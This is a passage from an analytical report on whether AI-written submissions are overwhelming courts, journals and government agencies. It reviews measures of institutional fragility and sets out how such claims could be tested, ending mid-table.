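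The ratings are useful, but they combine importance, relevance and persuasiveness, so an item can have three stars without showing a flood. One three-star item is a finding that AI wrote 51 per cent of spam by April 2025. That share doesn't show that the amount of spam increased, and sending spam was already very cheap.

Some of the catalogue's numbers also need updating. It lists a 51 per cent increase in callbacks from using AI in the cover-letter study. In the November 2026 version, Cui and colleagues put the increase at 44 per cent and call it only suggestive, because it could disappear if callbacks were already changing at slightly different rates for workers with and without access to the button.

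The catalogue lists only frictions that AI has removed or weakened, so it can't show how many have survived. A fair count would start from a list of everything people submit to institutions and check each item, including those where nothing has changed. Schmitz and colleagues started from a broad list, but a language model had chosen the services on it because they might be flooded.

### Who gets shut out when friction returns

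In 56 per cent of Schmitz and colleagues' cases, governments responded explicitly to the surge, usually with small measures such as published guidance on using AI.

| Response | Share of the 84 cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| AI tools for staff | 25% | Software in Brazil to detect fake medical certificates |
| Added friction | 17% | Blocking some internet addresses from a public consultation in Japan |
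| Redesigned service | 15% | A way to check in South Korea that case numbers are genuine |

Schmitz and colleagues conclude that flooding doesn't pose a severe operational risk. The strain so far has been moderate, mostly overworked staff and calls for more money or looser legal duties to respond. Barriers have also ended earlier surges, such as mass campaigns of public comments. Their conclusion is reasonable, but it relies mainly on precedent, because they didn't measure whether any of the recorded responses worked.

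They are more worried about access. Agencies can quickly introduce a fee or close an online form, but hiring staff or redesigning a service takes money and sometimes years. Once a surge has begun, adding barriers may be the only option that works in time. But barriers mostly deter people who are poor, vulnerable or less comfortable with technology, and some of them had only just gained access thanks to AI.

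The two people who were thinking of making a complaint show what a fee can do. Here the complaints body charges £60.

| | Weak claim worth £50 on average | Sound claim worth £54 on average |
|---|---|---|
| Written by hand | Costs £75, not made | Costs £75, not made |
| Written with a chatbot | Costs £7.50, made | Costs £7.50, made |
| With a chatbot and a fee | Costs £67.50, not made | Costs £67.50, not made |
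| With a chatbot and a fee that winners get back | Costs £61.50, not made | Costs £13.50, made |

An ordinary fee brings back the old situation, in which both people give up. A refundable fee works better than the old friction because it deters people according to their chance of losing. It would still shut out anyone who can't spare £60. Charging people to apply for welfare is also illegal in many places.

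Limits on the number of submissions don't depend on money. *Can peer review survive unrestricted AI use by reviewers?*, a blog post, describes the caps at two computer science conferences. ICLR allows 20 submissions per author, or one if none of a paper's authors is qualified to review. STOC allows five, and also requires a video in which the authors explain their paper. Such caps stop a few people from submitting dozens of papers, but they don't stop ten thousand people from each submitting one more. The video may not be a barrier for long, since AI can write the script and perhaps soon produce the rest. Schmitz and colleagues note that CAPTCHAs, the puzzles meant to keep bots off websites, no longer work reliably.

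For government services, they recommend preparing before a surge arrives. Digital identity checks would let an agency limit requests per person and fill in information it already has, which would make it easier for eligible people to apply. The checks wouldn't help with 4,000-page letters, but an agency could set a maximum length if the law allows it.

AI tools for staff could increase capacity without reducing access, but they could also remove human checks, as Robodebt did.

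Some of the extra demand is also desirable. Many benefits go unclaimed because they are hard to apply for, and governments budget accordingly. If 100,000 people are entitled to £1,000 each and chatbots raise the share who claim it from 70 to 90 per cent, the cost rises from £70 million to £90 million. This strains the budget, but the benefit reaches more of the people it was meant for. An agency that brought take-up back down to 70 per cent would save money by failing to pay 20,000 people what they are entitled to.

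### One flood or many?

Cheap chatbots are a common cause of the 84 cases, so these could be separate floods that came at around the same time. They are linked only if strain at one institution adds to the load at another, for example when people take complaints to court after an agency refuses them.

Schmitz and colleagues come closest to such a link with the German social courts, where they say claimants now contest costly refusals more often because it has become easy. But they don't give the number of refusals or the share that led to a lawsuit, and the form they filled in for each case has no field for effects on other bodies. None of the studies described here measures strain passing from one public body to another.

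The data needed would be fairly simple. Suppose an agency refuses 2,000 claims a year, and 5 per cent of those refusals go to court.

| | Refusals | Share that go to court | Court cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 2,000 | 5% | 100 |
| Only refusals rise | 3,000 | 5% | 150 |
| Only the share rises | 2,000 | 10% | 200 |
| Both rise | 3,000 | 10% | 300 |

If only refusals rise, the agency's flood has spread to the court. If only the share rises, the court has a separate flood, which helping the agency would not reduce. If both rise, the court gets 200 extra cases, more than the total of 150 that the two changes would have added separately. This counts as compounding if the null model adds the two effects, but a null model that multiplies them predicts exactly 200.

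The agency might also make worse decisions under pressure. More people would then have good reason to sue, and the share of claimants who win should rise. Schmitz and colleagues report no evidence that this has happened in the German courts. That is only weak evidence against a cascade, because making claims easier to write would also encourage people with poor cases to sue, which would lower the success rate.

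Journals provide a small measured example of work being passed from one institution to another. Gartenberg and colleagues traced the manuscripts that *Organization Science* rejected. Of those with the most AI writing, 1.9 per cent had appeared in another journal, compared with 0.8 per cent of those with the least. None was in a selective journal. The 1.9 per cent is only about eight papers, and rejected papers have always gone to other journals. But each rejection can create work for another journal's editors.

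Journals are also linked, less visibly, by the volunteers they share. *Organization Science* could double its number of senior editors because enough scholars were willing to serve, but other journals in the field recruit from the same people. If they all needed twice as many editors at once, most would not find enough.

### Whether there is enough time

Institutions have had time to respond, as the gradual view holds, and so far none of these studies has found one that collapsed. But how quickly they adapted varied enormously, and much of the difference seems to come from whether an institution can ignore what it receives. Employers on Freelancer.com gave less attention to letters within a month. *Organization Science* could reject a weak manuscript quickly, but an editor still had to look at it first. A court or benefits agency often has a legal duty to consider each case and explain its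 decision, and may need a new law to change that.

The journal's solution may also be temporary. If submissions kept growing by 42 per cent every two years, they would double in four years, and the journal would need twice as many editors again to keep their workloads the same. Schmitz and colleagues expect flooding to become more common as AI agents improve, so agencies could face the same problem with paid staff.

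There is less support for compounding. The cases fit "congested bureaucracy", one of the seven failure modes that Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues described, but they don't show that the other six make congestion worse. The journal is a better place to look because AI affected both its submissions and its reviews. If submissions rise by 42 per cent and less useful reviews make each one take 20 per cent more of an editor's time, the total work rises by about 70 per cent, modestly more than the 62 per cent from adding the two increases. The 20 per cent is invented, but the journal could find the real figure by recording how long editors spend on manuscripts with and without AI-written reviews.

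## Whether fragility can be measured before an institution fails

Governments need a measure of fragility to find their weakest institutions and strengthen them before a surge, and researchers need one to test whether a technology does more harm where fragility was already high. Both have to choose and apply the measure before the technology arrives, since otherwise every failure will look like proof of an earlier weakness.

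Early measurement also matters because the technology can change the indicator. Suppose two courts each have 5 vacancies. AI-written claims flood one court, and 10 of its overworked clerks resign. A researcher who counts vacancies afterwards will find 15 in the flooded court and 5 in the other, and may conclude that the flood did more harm where staffing was already poor, even though both courts started with the same number of vacancies.

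A very fragile institution may survive for decades if nothing much happens to it, so a forecast of failure is not quite a measure of fragility. The best-known measures, which cover whole countries, mostly mix the two.

### Ranking fragile states

The Fragile States Index scores 178 countries on 12 indicators, such as economic decline and the loss of skilled workers. Its publisher, the Fund for Peace, combines three kinds of evidence. Software searches 45 to 50 million English-language articles and reports a year for signs of trouble. Analysts add statistics from bodies such as the United Nations and the World Bank, and researchers separately review the year's events in each country.

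The index predicted the Arab Spring, the uprisings that began in Tunisia in late 2010, poorly. Good Authority's *Is ranking failed or fragile states a futile business?* (2014) points out that the 2010 edition put Syria, Libya, Egypt and Tunisia in the same bracket as Brazil, Turkey and Russia. Haken (2013), writing for the Fund for Peace, accepts that neither Tunisia nor Mali ranked among the countries most at risk before their crises. Buterbaugh, Calin and Marchant-Shapiro (2017), in *Predicting Revolt*, tested several fragility measures against the violence and regime changes of the Arab Spring and found that none had predictive value.

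Venger and Miethe report more favourable results in *Volatile Places, Volatile Times*. They studied 26 countries that had mass movements and found that the year before the protests was often one of the most fragile in a country's record. This is compatible with the other results, because a country's score can worsen before an uprising and still be better than those of dozens of countries that don't have one. But a study of only countries that had uprisings can't show how often an equally fragile year passes without one.

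The Fund for Peace promotes the index as a tool for early warning, which is a kind of prediction. This weakens the reply from the index's defenders, reported by New Security Beat, that it is "not a prediction model" but an annual description.

Good Authority objects that people use the index to predict violence even though violence is one of its indicators. Refugee numbers are also ambiguous, since a country may produce few refugees because people feel safe or because the state stops them from leaving. ACLED, which collects data on armed conflict, thought that ranking Malawi as more fragile than Libya showed a basic misunderstanding of what makes a state vulnerable.

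A score that depends partly on a problem's prominence in the media poses a further difficulty for research on technology. It could rise when the internet spreads simply because journalists publish more about problems that were always there.

### Forecasting political instability

The Political Instability Task Force, a group of researchers funded by the CIA, built a model that makes explicit forecasts. Goldstone, Bates and colleagues, in *A Global Model for Forecasting Political Instability* (2010), describe how they matched 117 outbreaks of civil war, democratic breakdown and similar crises with stable countries from the same region and year. They then looked for conditions two years earlier that distinguished the two groups. They tried a large number of variables and kept four:

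| Variable | Comparison | Odds of instability |
|---|---|---|
| Type of regime | Partial democracy with factionalism, against full autocracy | 37 times as high |
| Conflict nearby | Four or more neighbours with armed conflicts, against fewer | 22 times as high |
| Infant mortality | Country at the 75th percentile, against one at the 25th | 6.6 times as high |
| State-led discrimination | Present, against absent | 1.9 times as high |

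Factionalism here means uncompromising competition between polarised blocs. The larger ratios are very uncertain (the one for regime type could plausibly be from 13 to 101), but the model correctly classified over 80 per cent of both the crises and the stable cases.

The political scientist James Vreeland objected that the coding of factionalism takes some low-level violence into account, so the model might be using violence to predict violence. When Goldstone and colleagues added separate measures of violence and protest to check this, the results for regime type hardly changed, which is a good reply to the objection.

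They also tested how well the model would have done as a forecast for 1995 to 2004. For each year, they estimated the coefficients from earlier data only, ranked every eligible country, and counted the riskiest fifth as predictions of instability:

| | Became unstable | Stayed stable |
|---|---|---|
| In the riskiest fifth | 18 | 233 |
| Not in the riskiest fifth | 3 | 992 |

Each entry is one country in one year. The model predicted 18 of the 21 outbreaks of instability, or 86 per cent, but 93 per cent of its warnings were false alarms. Instability is rare, occurring in under 2 per cent of country-years, so even a modest error rate among the stable countries produces far more false alarms than there are crises. The warnings were still informative, since 7.2 per cent of the flagged country-years led to instability, against 0.3 per cent of the others.

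The yearly count also makes the model look worse than it is. If a country stays on the list for five years and becomes unstable in the fifth, the table records four false alarms and one success. In the riskiest tenth, 14 outbreaks occurred in about 125 country-years, a risk of roughly 11 per cent a year. Over five years that compounds to about 44 per cent, and Goldstone and colleagues separately estimate that almost half of the countries entering this group become unstable within five years. The model is therefore fairly good at identifying where trouble is likely over the next five or ten years, but poor at predicting whether a particular country will fail in a particular year.

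The test was not fully independent. Goldstone and colleagues estimated the coefficients from earlier data, but they had chosen the four variables using records up to 2003, which include most of the test period. In *The Future is a Moving Target*, Bowlsby, Chenoweth and colleagues (2019) found that the model's predictive power peaked during the test period and has been relatively poor since. The Arab uprisings account for only part of the decline. Bowlsby and colleagues conclude that the causes of instability change over time.

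A fragility score that worked well before a new technology arrived may not predict the technology's effects if the technology changes what makes institutions fail. Using a simpler model doesn't remove this risk. *Explainable models for forecasting the emergence of political instability* (Baillie, Howe and colleagues, 2021) uses only the type of government, infant mortality and the years since the last crisis, but the relationships between these variables and instability could also change.

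The Task Force model also combines fragility with stress, because it counts war in four neighbouring countries, which isn't a weakness in the country's own institutions. And it gives one score per country, so a government can't use it to identify which of its courts or agencies is in the worst condition.

### Slower recovery as a warning sign

Another approach is to watch how quickly a system recovers from everyday disturbances. Suppose x(t) is how far a court's backlog is above or below its normal level in week t. A simple model is:

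x(t+1) = r x(t) + noise

Here r is the share of a deviation that remains a week later, and the noise is a new random disturbance each week. If r is 0.5, an excess backlog of 10 cases falls to 5 after a week and 2.5 after two. If r is 0.9, it falls only to 9 and then to 8.1.

Slow recovery also makes the backlog vary more, because old disturbances are still there when new ones arrive. If the disturbances are independent, next week's variance equals r² times this week's variance plus the variance of the noise. In the long run the variance is the same every week, so:

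variance = noise variance / (1 − r²)

| | r = 0.5 | r = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of a deviation left after five weeks | 3% | 59% |
| Variance, if the noise variance is 1 | 1.33 | 5.26 |
| Correlation between one week and the next | 0.5 | 0.9 |

Raising r from 0.5 to 0.9 therefore roughly quadruples the variance. In many mathematical models, r gets closer to 1 as a system approaches a tipping point, a pattern that researchers call critical slowing down. Scheffer, Bascompte and colleagues (2009), in *Early-warning signals for critical transitions*, argued that rising variance and rising correlation could warn of sudden changes in systems as different as lakes, the climate and financial markets. An observer can look for these signals without a detailed theory of how the system works. But they also recognised that a large shock can cause a sudden change without any warning.

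Variance can also rise for other reasons. If AI makes the random surges of claims twice as large, the variance of the court's backlog also quadruples, even though r is still 0.5 and the court recovers as quickly as ever. The court is under more stress but is no more fragile. The correlation between weeks helps to distinguish greater stress from greater fragility, but estimating it takes a lot of data. With two years of monthly figures and a true r of 0.5, the margin of error is about 0.35, so the court's managers could easily miss a serious decline or imagine one.

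*Early warning signals and the prosecutor's fallacy* (Boettiger and Hastings, 2012) identifies a flaw in much of the historical evidence. Researchers pick systems that are known to have collapsed and look back for warning signs. This is similar to the prosecutor's fallacy, which confuses the probability of the evidence if a suspect is innocent with the probability that the suspect is innocent given the evidence. Boettiger and Hastings simulated systems that were not approaching a tipping point and selected those that had collapsed by chance. The usual warning signs appeared in these systems more often than they should have, because a system that collapses by chance has usually drifted far from normal, and such a drift looks much like slow recovery.

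This objection applies to *European Neolithic societies showed early warning signals of population collapse* (Downey, Haas and Shennan, 2016), which used the method on early farming societies, estimating their populations from radiocarbon dates. Variance and correlation both rose before the collapse in seven of nine regions. The study used simulations to rule out several errors in the dating, but it only covered regions where the population had collapsed, so it can't show how often the same signs appeared where there was no collapse.

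Evidence from financial markets is less encouraging. In *Lack of Critical Slowing Down Suggests that Financial Meltdowns Are Not Critical Transitions* (2016), Guttal, Raghavendra and colleagues examined major crashes in American and European stock markets over the past century. Variability rose before the crashes, but the markets did not recover more slowly from disturbances. Rising variability may be a useful warning for investors, but it isn't good evidence that a market has lost resilience.

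An institution's recovery from small disturbances may also reveal little about whether it would recover from large ones. Kovalenko and Sornette (2012), in *Dynamical Diagnosis and Solutions for Resilient Natural and Social Systems*, distinguish how fast a system returns to normal from how large a shock it can recover from. An office that clears small backlogs with weekend overtime will seem to recover quickly until a surge exceeds what overtime can handle.

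The method makes most sense for institutions that are running out of slack. An office that can decide 100 cases a week and receives 80 will clear 60 extra cases in three weeks. If it receives 95 a week, clearing them takes twelve weeks. But a manager who knows the office's capacity and caseload can work out its slack without waiting years for a statistical signal. Slowing down is a more useful signal where nobody knows the capacity, as with public trust, though a monthly poll would take a long time to provide enough data.

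### Stress tests

A stress test comes closest to the definition of fragility, because it estimates how much an institution would lose under a specified stress. Bank supervisors have relied on such tests since the 2008 financial crisis. They describe a hypothetical severe recession, estimate each bank's losses and income under it, and check whether the bank would still have enough capital, which is the owners' money that absorbs losses. Suppose a bank starts with capital worth 10 per cent of its risk-weighted assets. If it loses the equivalent of 7 per cent of those assets and earns 3 per cent, it ends with capital of 6 per cent, which is enough to pass a test with a minimum of 5 per cent.

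Dexia, a Franco-Belgian bank, passed a stress test a few months before it failed. In July 2011 the European Banking Authority calculated that Dexia would have a core capital ratio of 10.4 per cent under the test's adverse scenario, more than twice the pass mark of 5. In October, Belgium, France and Luxembourg had to rescue the bank and break it up. Dexia had funded long-term lending with short-term borrowing, and its lenders withdrew as fears about European government debt grew. The test mainly assessed whether banks had enough capital and didn't directly assess whether they could run out of cash.

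A stress test measures fragility only to the stresses its designers thought of. A bank with plenty of capital, for example, can still be fragile if its lenders can withdraw their money overnight. This limitation matters especially for general-purpose technologies, because people keep finding new uses for them. Stress tests are also hard to validate. The real crisis never quite matches the scenario, and a bank that fails the test usually has to raise capital, which makes it less likely to collapse. If it then survives, nobody can be sure whether the test was wrong or the new capital prevented a collapse.

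Most public institutions don't have stress tests, but many could run a simple version from their own records. Imagine a complaints office that receives 80 cases a week:

| Stage | Cases it can handle each week | Rise in cases that would exceed its capacity |
|---|---|---|
| Registering the complaint | 150 | 88% |
| Investigating it | 100 | 25% |
| Approving the decision | 90 | 13% |

If cases rose by 20 per cent, decisions would be delayed because only a few people are allowed to sign them. A manager who counted only the investigators would overlook this and think the office could absorb the rise. The office could also test two stresses together, such as 10 per cent more cases and the loss of one senior official, because the combination might cause harm even if neither would alone.

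Such arithmetic leaves out how people behave under pressure. Kovalenko and Sornette propose "crisis flight simulators", exercises in which decision-makers work through invented crises, because they think people learn little about their own errors from reading about other people's. They also describe an institution's response to a shock with four numbers: how far performance falls, how long the fall takes, how much performance recovers, and how long the recovery takes. A single pass mark would not distinguish an office that drops from 100 decisions a week to 70 within two weeks and is back at 95 after ten weeks from one that stays at 70. But they warn that the four numbers depend on the shock's severity and duration, so an office's response to a small surge may not predict its response to a large one.

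### Auditing services before a surge

An audit of exposure requires less data than a stress test because the auditor scores features of a service instead of calculating its losses. Schmitz and colleagues propose such an audit for AI-driven surges in requests to government. Their risk matrix has 13 factors, five for the likelihood of a surge and eight for its severity.

| | Factor | When the risk is higher |
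|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | What AI agents can do | They can handle more of the application |
| Likelihood | Access to those agents | Capable tools are cheap or free |
| Likelihood | How people apply | Through an open text box, not in person |
| Likelihood | Effort of applying | The effort used to put many people off |
| Likelihood | Benefit of applying | A successful claim is worth a lot |
| Severity | Efficiency and flexibility of the service (four factors) | Staff can't process simple cases automatically or add capacity quickly |
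| Severity | Budgets and entitlements | The agency can't easily change them |
| Severity | Legal duties | The agency must examine or answer every request |
| Severity | Assumed take-up | The budget assumes many eligible people won't claim |
| Severity | Cost of success | Each successful claim leads to a payment or a court case |

Schmitz and colleagues think the near-term risk is highest for services that offer people money but used to be difficult to apply for, such as tax refunds and civil claims. A hard limit on applications can offset this risk. If each citizen can file only one tax return a year, AI can bring in people who never filed before, but no one can file twice.

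Likelihood corresponds mostly to exposure to the technology in the amplification equation, and severity corresponds mostly to fragility. Measuring likelihood and severity separately is an advantage over the Fragile States Index, which combines the pressures on a state with its capacity to manage them. The first two factors are roughly the same for every service in a country, so they help predict when surges will come but do little to show which service will suffer most.

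The matrix has not yet passed any test. Schmitz and colleagues say they built it largely from theory and earlier surges, did not place their own 84 cases in it, and have not checked whether its factors predict anything. Even a good match with those cases would be weak evidence, because the cases helped to suggest the factors. Schmitz and colleagues recommend testing the factors within a single country.

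To test whether fragility can be measured in advance, researchers could score 200 services now on how likely each is to have a surge in cases, publish the dated ranking, and record every service's caseload for the next two years. Suppose 20 services then have a surge well above their previous trend. If the ranking were useless, about 4 of the 20 would be among the 40 services with the highest scores, and it would be very unlikely for 12 to be. The researchers would need figures from all 200 services, because officials at a service with a high score may be quicker to notice a surge and blame AI for it.

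The severity score needs a separate check among services whose caseloads grew by about the same amount. If the score measures fragility, delays should grow more in the services with high scores. A correct forecast of where the surges happened would not show that the score measures fragility.

Either score should also predict better than a simpler measure. If last year's backlog predicted the new delays just as well, there would be little reason to score 13 factors. A successful audit could also appear wrong, because a government that repaired the services at the top of the list would prevent the predicted failures. The researchers would have to record those repairs, or compare repaired services with similar ones still waiting.

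### Which measures work for a single institution

The measures with the longest record of testing are the least useful for choosing which court or agency to repair:

| Measure | Evidence so far | Where it can be used |
|---|---|---|
| Fragile States Index | Mixed, and poor for the Arab Spring | Countries |
| Task Force model | Good for 1995 to 2004, weaker since | Countries |
| Critical slowing down | Disputed for societies and markets | Markets, populations and perhaps institutions with long weekly records |
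| Stress test | Informative about the chosen stress, but can miss others | Banks and institutions that know their capacity |
| Audit of exposure | Untested | Single services |

For a single institution, the most sensible approach is probably to audit its services to find those most likely to face a surge, then stress-test them. The Task Force model is better suited to deciding which countries to watch. Its many false alarms would matter a great deal if a warning led to sanctions or the withdrawal of aid, but less if it led only to closer attention.

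Fragility measures for single institutions should be easier to validate than forecasts of national collapse, because researchers don't have to wait for a collapse. If one court in fifty fails each year, a sample of 100 courts will have only about two failures a year. But researchers can measure delays at all 100, so they could use a single surge in cases to test whether the courts with the worst fragility scores slowed down the most.

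## How to design a test of a systemic-fragility claim

Even with a good measure of fragility, a test can go wrong if researchers study only institutions that failed, or if the technology reached every institution at once, leaving no institutions without it for comparison. Most of these problems have at least a partial remedy.

### Cases chosen because they failed

Testing whether a weakness contributed to failure requires comparing the institutions that failed with those that survived. Suppose 8 of 10 agencies that failed after adopting a new technology had old computer systems. If 80 of the 100 agencies that adopted it and survived also had old systems, the rate is the same in both groups, and the comparison gives no evidence that old systems contributed to the failures.

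To avoid sampling only positive cases, researchers can first define a group, such as every agency that adopted the technology in a given year, and then study all of it or a random sample. The 84 surges that Schmitz and colleagues collected can't be used this way, because the dataset includes only positive cases. For a fairer estimate, they recommend analysing caseloads over time, surveying citizens about their use of AI agents, and studying usage data.

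### Climate and war

The closest precedent is the debate over whether climate change is a "threat multiplier", meaning that drought or heat makes war more likely where tensions already exist. *Quantifying the influence of climate on human conflict* (Hsiang, Burke and Miguel, 2013) combined the results of 60 studies and found that the risk of conflict between groups rose by an average of 11.1 per cent when temperature or rainfall departed from normal by one standard deviation.

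In *One effect to rule them all?*, Buhaug, Nordkvelle and colleagues (2014) objected that the studies were not independent. Of the 22 on modern conflict between groups, 19 included African countries, and more than half of those covered only sub-Saharan Africa since 1980. Several studies of the same wars provide much less evidence than the same number of studies of different wars, so the average was less certain than it appeared.

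They also objected to the mixture of outcomes, which ranged from non-violent land grabs to civil wars, and to the choice of results. Hsiang and colleagues used a single 2004 paper for the link between national rainfall and civil conflict, although later papers had reached other conclusions. From each study, they also took only one climate measure, often the one with the strongest effect.

Buhaug and colleagues repeated the analysis with only civil conflicts, all the main climate measures, and a delay of one period between climate and conflict. The typical effect fell to 3.5 per cent, and they couldn't distinguish it from zero. The estimate rose only somewhat when they allowed for fighting that broke out in the same year as a drought, which the delay might have hidden. The range of plausible effects included large ones in both directions, so their result doesn't show that climate is harmless.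 They also doubt that any average over such different studies means much.

The average effect of climate on conflict across countries doesn't show whether climate is a threat multiplier. Suppose a drought raises the risk of war by 40 per cent in the tenth of countries with the weakest governments and has no effect elsewhere. The multiplier claim is then true, but the average effect is only 4 per cent, which a study could easily miss. If a drought instead raised the risk by 11 per cent in every country, the average would be higher, but weak governments would make no difference to the proportional effect.

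Hsiang and colleagues replied, and the argument about evidence continued. Adams, Ide and colleagues (2018) found in *Sampling bias in climate–conflict research* that researchers favoured places that were easy to study, and that studies of a few cases mostly chose places with conflict. Such studies can't explain why many places with severe droughts stay peaceful. Mach, Kraan and colleagues (2019) then used structured expert judgement in *Climate as a risk factor for armed conflict*. In this method, specialists give their estimates separately and discuss their reasons. The experts included Burke and Buhaug, who had been on opposite sides of the argument.

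The experts agreed that climate has affected armed conflict within countries, but that poverty and weak states matter considerably more. This settled part of the dispute about whether there is any effect, but left open how and under what conditions climate leads to conflict, the questions that matter most for a claim about fragility. Their agreement is also not new evidence, because they had all read the same disputed studies.

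### A technology that reaches everyone at once

Droughts strike some countries and not others, but AI chatbots became available to nearly everybody with an internet connection at the same time, so *Access to Justice in the Age of AI* (Shah and Levy, 2026) had no comparison group. The paper covers more than 4.5 million civil cases in American federal courts, excluding those brought by prisoners. For two decades, about 11 per cent of cases involved somebody without a lawyer. The share reached 16.8 per cent in the 2025 fiscal year, when there were 41,490 such cases, compared with an average of 23,210 before 2023.

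Shah and Levy can compare these figures only with earlier years, and they don't claim to show that AI caused the rise. Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* offers two other explanations. Household debt has grown since 2021, and people who can't pay their debts can't pay lawyers either. Federal agencies also cut back their enforcement of consumer and civil rights law in 2025, which may have left more people to sue on their own. *The New Pro Se*, a separate analysis of about 2.8 million filings, finds a similar rise that persists after adjusting for earlier trends. The adjustments make a gradual cause less likely, but they don't rule out a sudden one like the 2025 cuts.

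Sources disagree even about how self-represented filings changed around the Great Recession, which began in late 2007. Shah and Levy report that the self-represented share hardly moved. Georgetown Law reads their data as showing a 42 per cent increase in the number of self-represented filings from 2008 to 2012, while MLex's *AI Drives Spike In Pro Se Filings But Not Courtroom Success* gives nearly 13 per cent from 2007 to 2013. Some of the difference probably comes from which years and cases were counted, so researchers should fix both before they look at the results.

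The best remedy is to compare institutions or cases that differ in their exposure to the technology. Shah and Levy divided 86 types of case by how often people had represented themselves before AI. Self-representation rose sharply in the types where it was already common, such as civil rights, and barely changed in the others, such as patents. This fits both the AI explanation, since a chatbot can draft a simple complaint but can't run a patent trial, and the debt explanation, since people with patents tend to be richer. A better comparison would use a difference in exposure that is unrelated to wealth.

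Shah and Levy also ran AI-detection software on 1,600 complaints. It flagged 1 of the 800 from 2019 to 2022 and 18 per cent of those from early 2026. Georgetown Law objects that the accuracy study they cite didn't test the software on legal documents, and that such tools often make mistakes. The low rate in the earlier complaints, which were legal documents too, largely resolves the worry about false alarms. The more serious limitation is that somebody who used AI to write a complaint might have sued anyway.

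Comparing institutions with different levels of exposure also misses any harm they all share. If AI adds 5 weeks of delay in all courts and 3 more in the most exposed ones, the comparison shows only the extra 3 weeks.

### Harm that adaptation hides

The science fiction magazine *Clarkesworld* received about five times its usual number of submissions in February 2023 and temporarily stopped accepting them. A researcher who measured only how quickly the editors answered would have missed the writers who couldn't submit anything.

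In the federal courts too, steady case durations may hide harm. Shah and Levy found that the courts still resolve self-represented cases about as quickly as before the pandemic. But by the second quarter of 2025, these cases were producing 158 per cent more docket entries per court in their first 180 days than before AI. Docket entries record events such as motions, orders and hearings, so the courts had much more to deal with. They may have had enough slack to absorb the extra work, or judges and clerks may be working longer hours or spending less time on each case. Only the last two would be signs of harm, and case durations don't show whether either is happening.

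Researchers need to measure effort and quality as well as speed. For a court, that could mean staff hours per case and the share of decisions that higher courts overturn. They should also record when each institution hired staff, raised a fee or closed a channel, so they can examine the months before it responded. Comparing institutions that responded with those that didn't is risky, because the worst affected usually respond first, and their responses could then appear to have caused the damage.

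### Rare collapses and vague predictions

Suppose none of the 94 federal district courts collapses in three years. Those 282 court-years without a collapse would still be compatible with a risk of about 1 per cent a year for each court, or about one collapse a year across all 94. If a common cause could bring down many courts together, the three years would be even weaker evidence that the risk is low.

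Measuring delays instead avoids this problem, but small delays may not show how close an institution is to a limit. A court that slows down by 10 per cent when cases rise by 20 per cent might slow down by another 10 per cent after the next rise, or it might stop working. Researchers can therefore defend a conclusion about delay much more easily than one about collapse.

A claim also needs a date and a threshold, and "AI will overwhelm the courts" has neither. A testable version would be "By 30 September 2028, at least 10 of the 94 district courts will take twice as long to resolve a typical civil case as they did in 2019." Whoever makes the claim would also have to specify which official figures will be used to judge it. The threshold of 10 courts is arbitrary, but setting it now prevents anyone from choosing a more convenient one later.

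### Why interactions need large samples

Amplification and compounding are both interactions, in which the effect of one thing depends on another. Interactions are harder to detect than an average effect because estimating them relies on smaller groups.

Suppose N courts are split equally into four groups by whether they are sound or weak and whether they are exposed to a technology. Let σ be the standard deviation of delay within each group. The average delay of n courts from the same group then has a variance of σ²/n.

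The average effect of the technology is the difference between the exposed half and the unexposed half. Its variance is

σ²/(N/2) + σ²/(N/2) = 4σ²/N

so its standard error, the typical size of a chance error, is 2σ/√N.

The interaction is the technology's effect in weak courts minus its effect in sound ones. It uses the averages of all four groups, each with a variance of σ²/(N/4), or 4σ²/N. These variances add up to 16σ²/N, so the standard error is 4σ/√N, twice that of the technology's average effect across all courts.

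If the interaction is also half the size of the average effect, its standard error has to fall to a quarter of its original size for the study to detect it as reliably as the average effect. Standard errors shrink with the square root of the sample size, so this takes 4² = 16 times as many courts.

For example, suppose the technology adds 6 weeks of delay in sound courts and 10 in weak ones. The average effect is 8 weeks and the interaction is 4. With a standard deviation of 20 weeks, an 80 per cent chance of detecting each effect at the usual 5 per cent significance level requires:

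| What the researchers want to detect | Size | Courts needed |
|---|---|---|
| Average effect | 8 weeks | 196 |
| Interaction as large as the average effect | 8 weeks | 784 |
| Interaction half as large | 4 weeks | 3,136 |

A strong interaction is much easier to find. If the technology added nothing in sound courts and 16 weeks in weak ones, the average effect would still be 8 weeks but the interaction would be 16, and 196 courts would be enough to detect either. A modest study can therefore test whether only weak institutions suffer, but it is too small to test whether they suffer somewhat more than sound ones.

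Comparing each court with its own past reduces the number of courts a study needs, because it removes lasting differences between courts. If this cut the standard deviation from 20 weeks to 5, the study would need 196 courts instead of 3,136. Having millions of cases helps much less, because cases in one court share the same judges and backlog.

Random mistakes in classifying courts shrink the estimated interaction. If researchers put 10 per cent of courts in the wrong group for fragility and 10 per cent in the wrong group for exposure, a true interaction of 4 weeks will be estimated at about 2.6 weeks. The study will then need around 2.4 times as many courts to detect it as reliably.

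### A test in the federal courts

The federal courts would suit a test of amplification because they all keep similar records and can't simply refuse cases. They also can't respond to a surge in cases by adding permanent judgeships, which only Congress can do. Shah and Levy group cases by type rather than grouping courts by backlog, so their findings don't show whether the weakest courts slowed down most.

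Researchers could rank the 94 district courts by pending cases per judge, averaged over 2015 to 2017. They would measure baseline delays in a separate period, 2018 and 2019, because a court that has an unusually bad year tends to improve the next year anyway.

Researchers could measure exposure by each court's filing rules before ChatGPT. Some courts let people without lawyers file online, while others made them use paper, and pasting AI-written text into an online system is easier than printing and posting it. Because paper filing may be only a weak barrier, researchers would first need to check whether self-represented cases rose more in the courts with online filing. If they didn't, the comparison can't show anything about AI.

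The outcome would be the share of cases still open 180 days after filing, because the average duration of finished cases understates how long recent cases take. Suppose half of all cases take 6 months and half take 18, so the true average is a year. Among cases filed 6 months ago, only the quick ones have finished, and their average is 6 months. Shah and Levy avoid this problem by counting only cases filed at least 180 days before their data end. Researchers should also hold the mix of case types constant, since an increase in simple cases could make a court look faster.

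| Part of the test | In the federal courts |
|---|---|
| Outcome | Change in the share of cases still open after 180 days, from 2018–2019 to 2024–2025 |
| Comparison | Easy against hard filing, separately for courts with large and small backlogs |
| Main confounders | The pandemic, household debt and weaker federal enforcement |
| Amplification predicts | Easy filing adds more delay where backlogs were already large |
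| Compounding predicts | Easy filing adds more delay where a second stress arrives too, even if the court was sound before |
| The gradual view predicts | Little added delay, or delay that shrinks as courts adapt |

The result might look like this, in invented figures:

| Courts | Open after 180 days, before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small backlog, hard filing | 50% | 52% | +2 points |
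| Small backlog, easy filing | 50% | 56% | +6 points |
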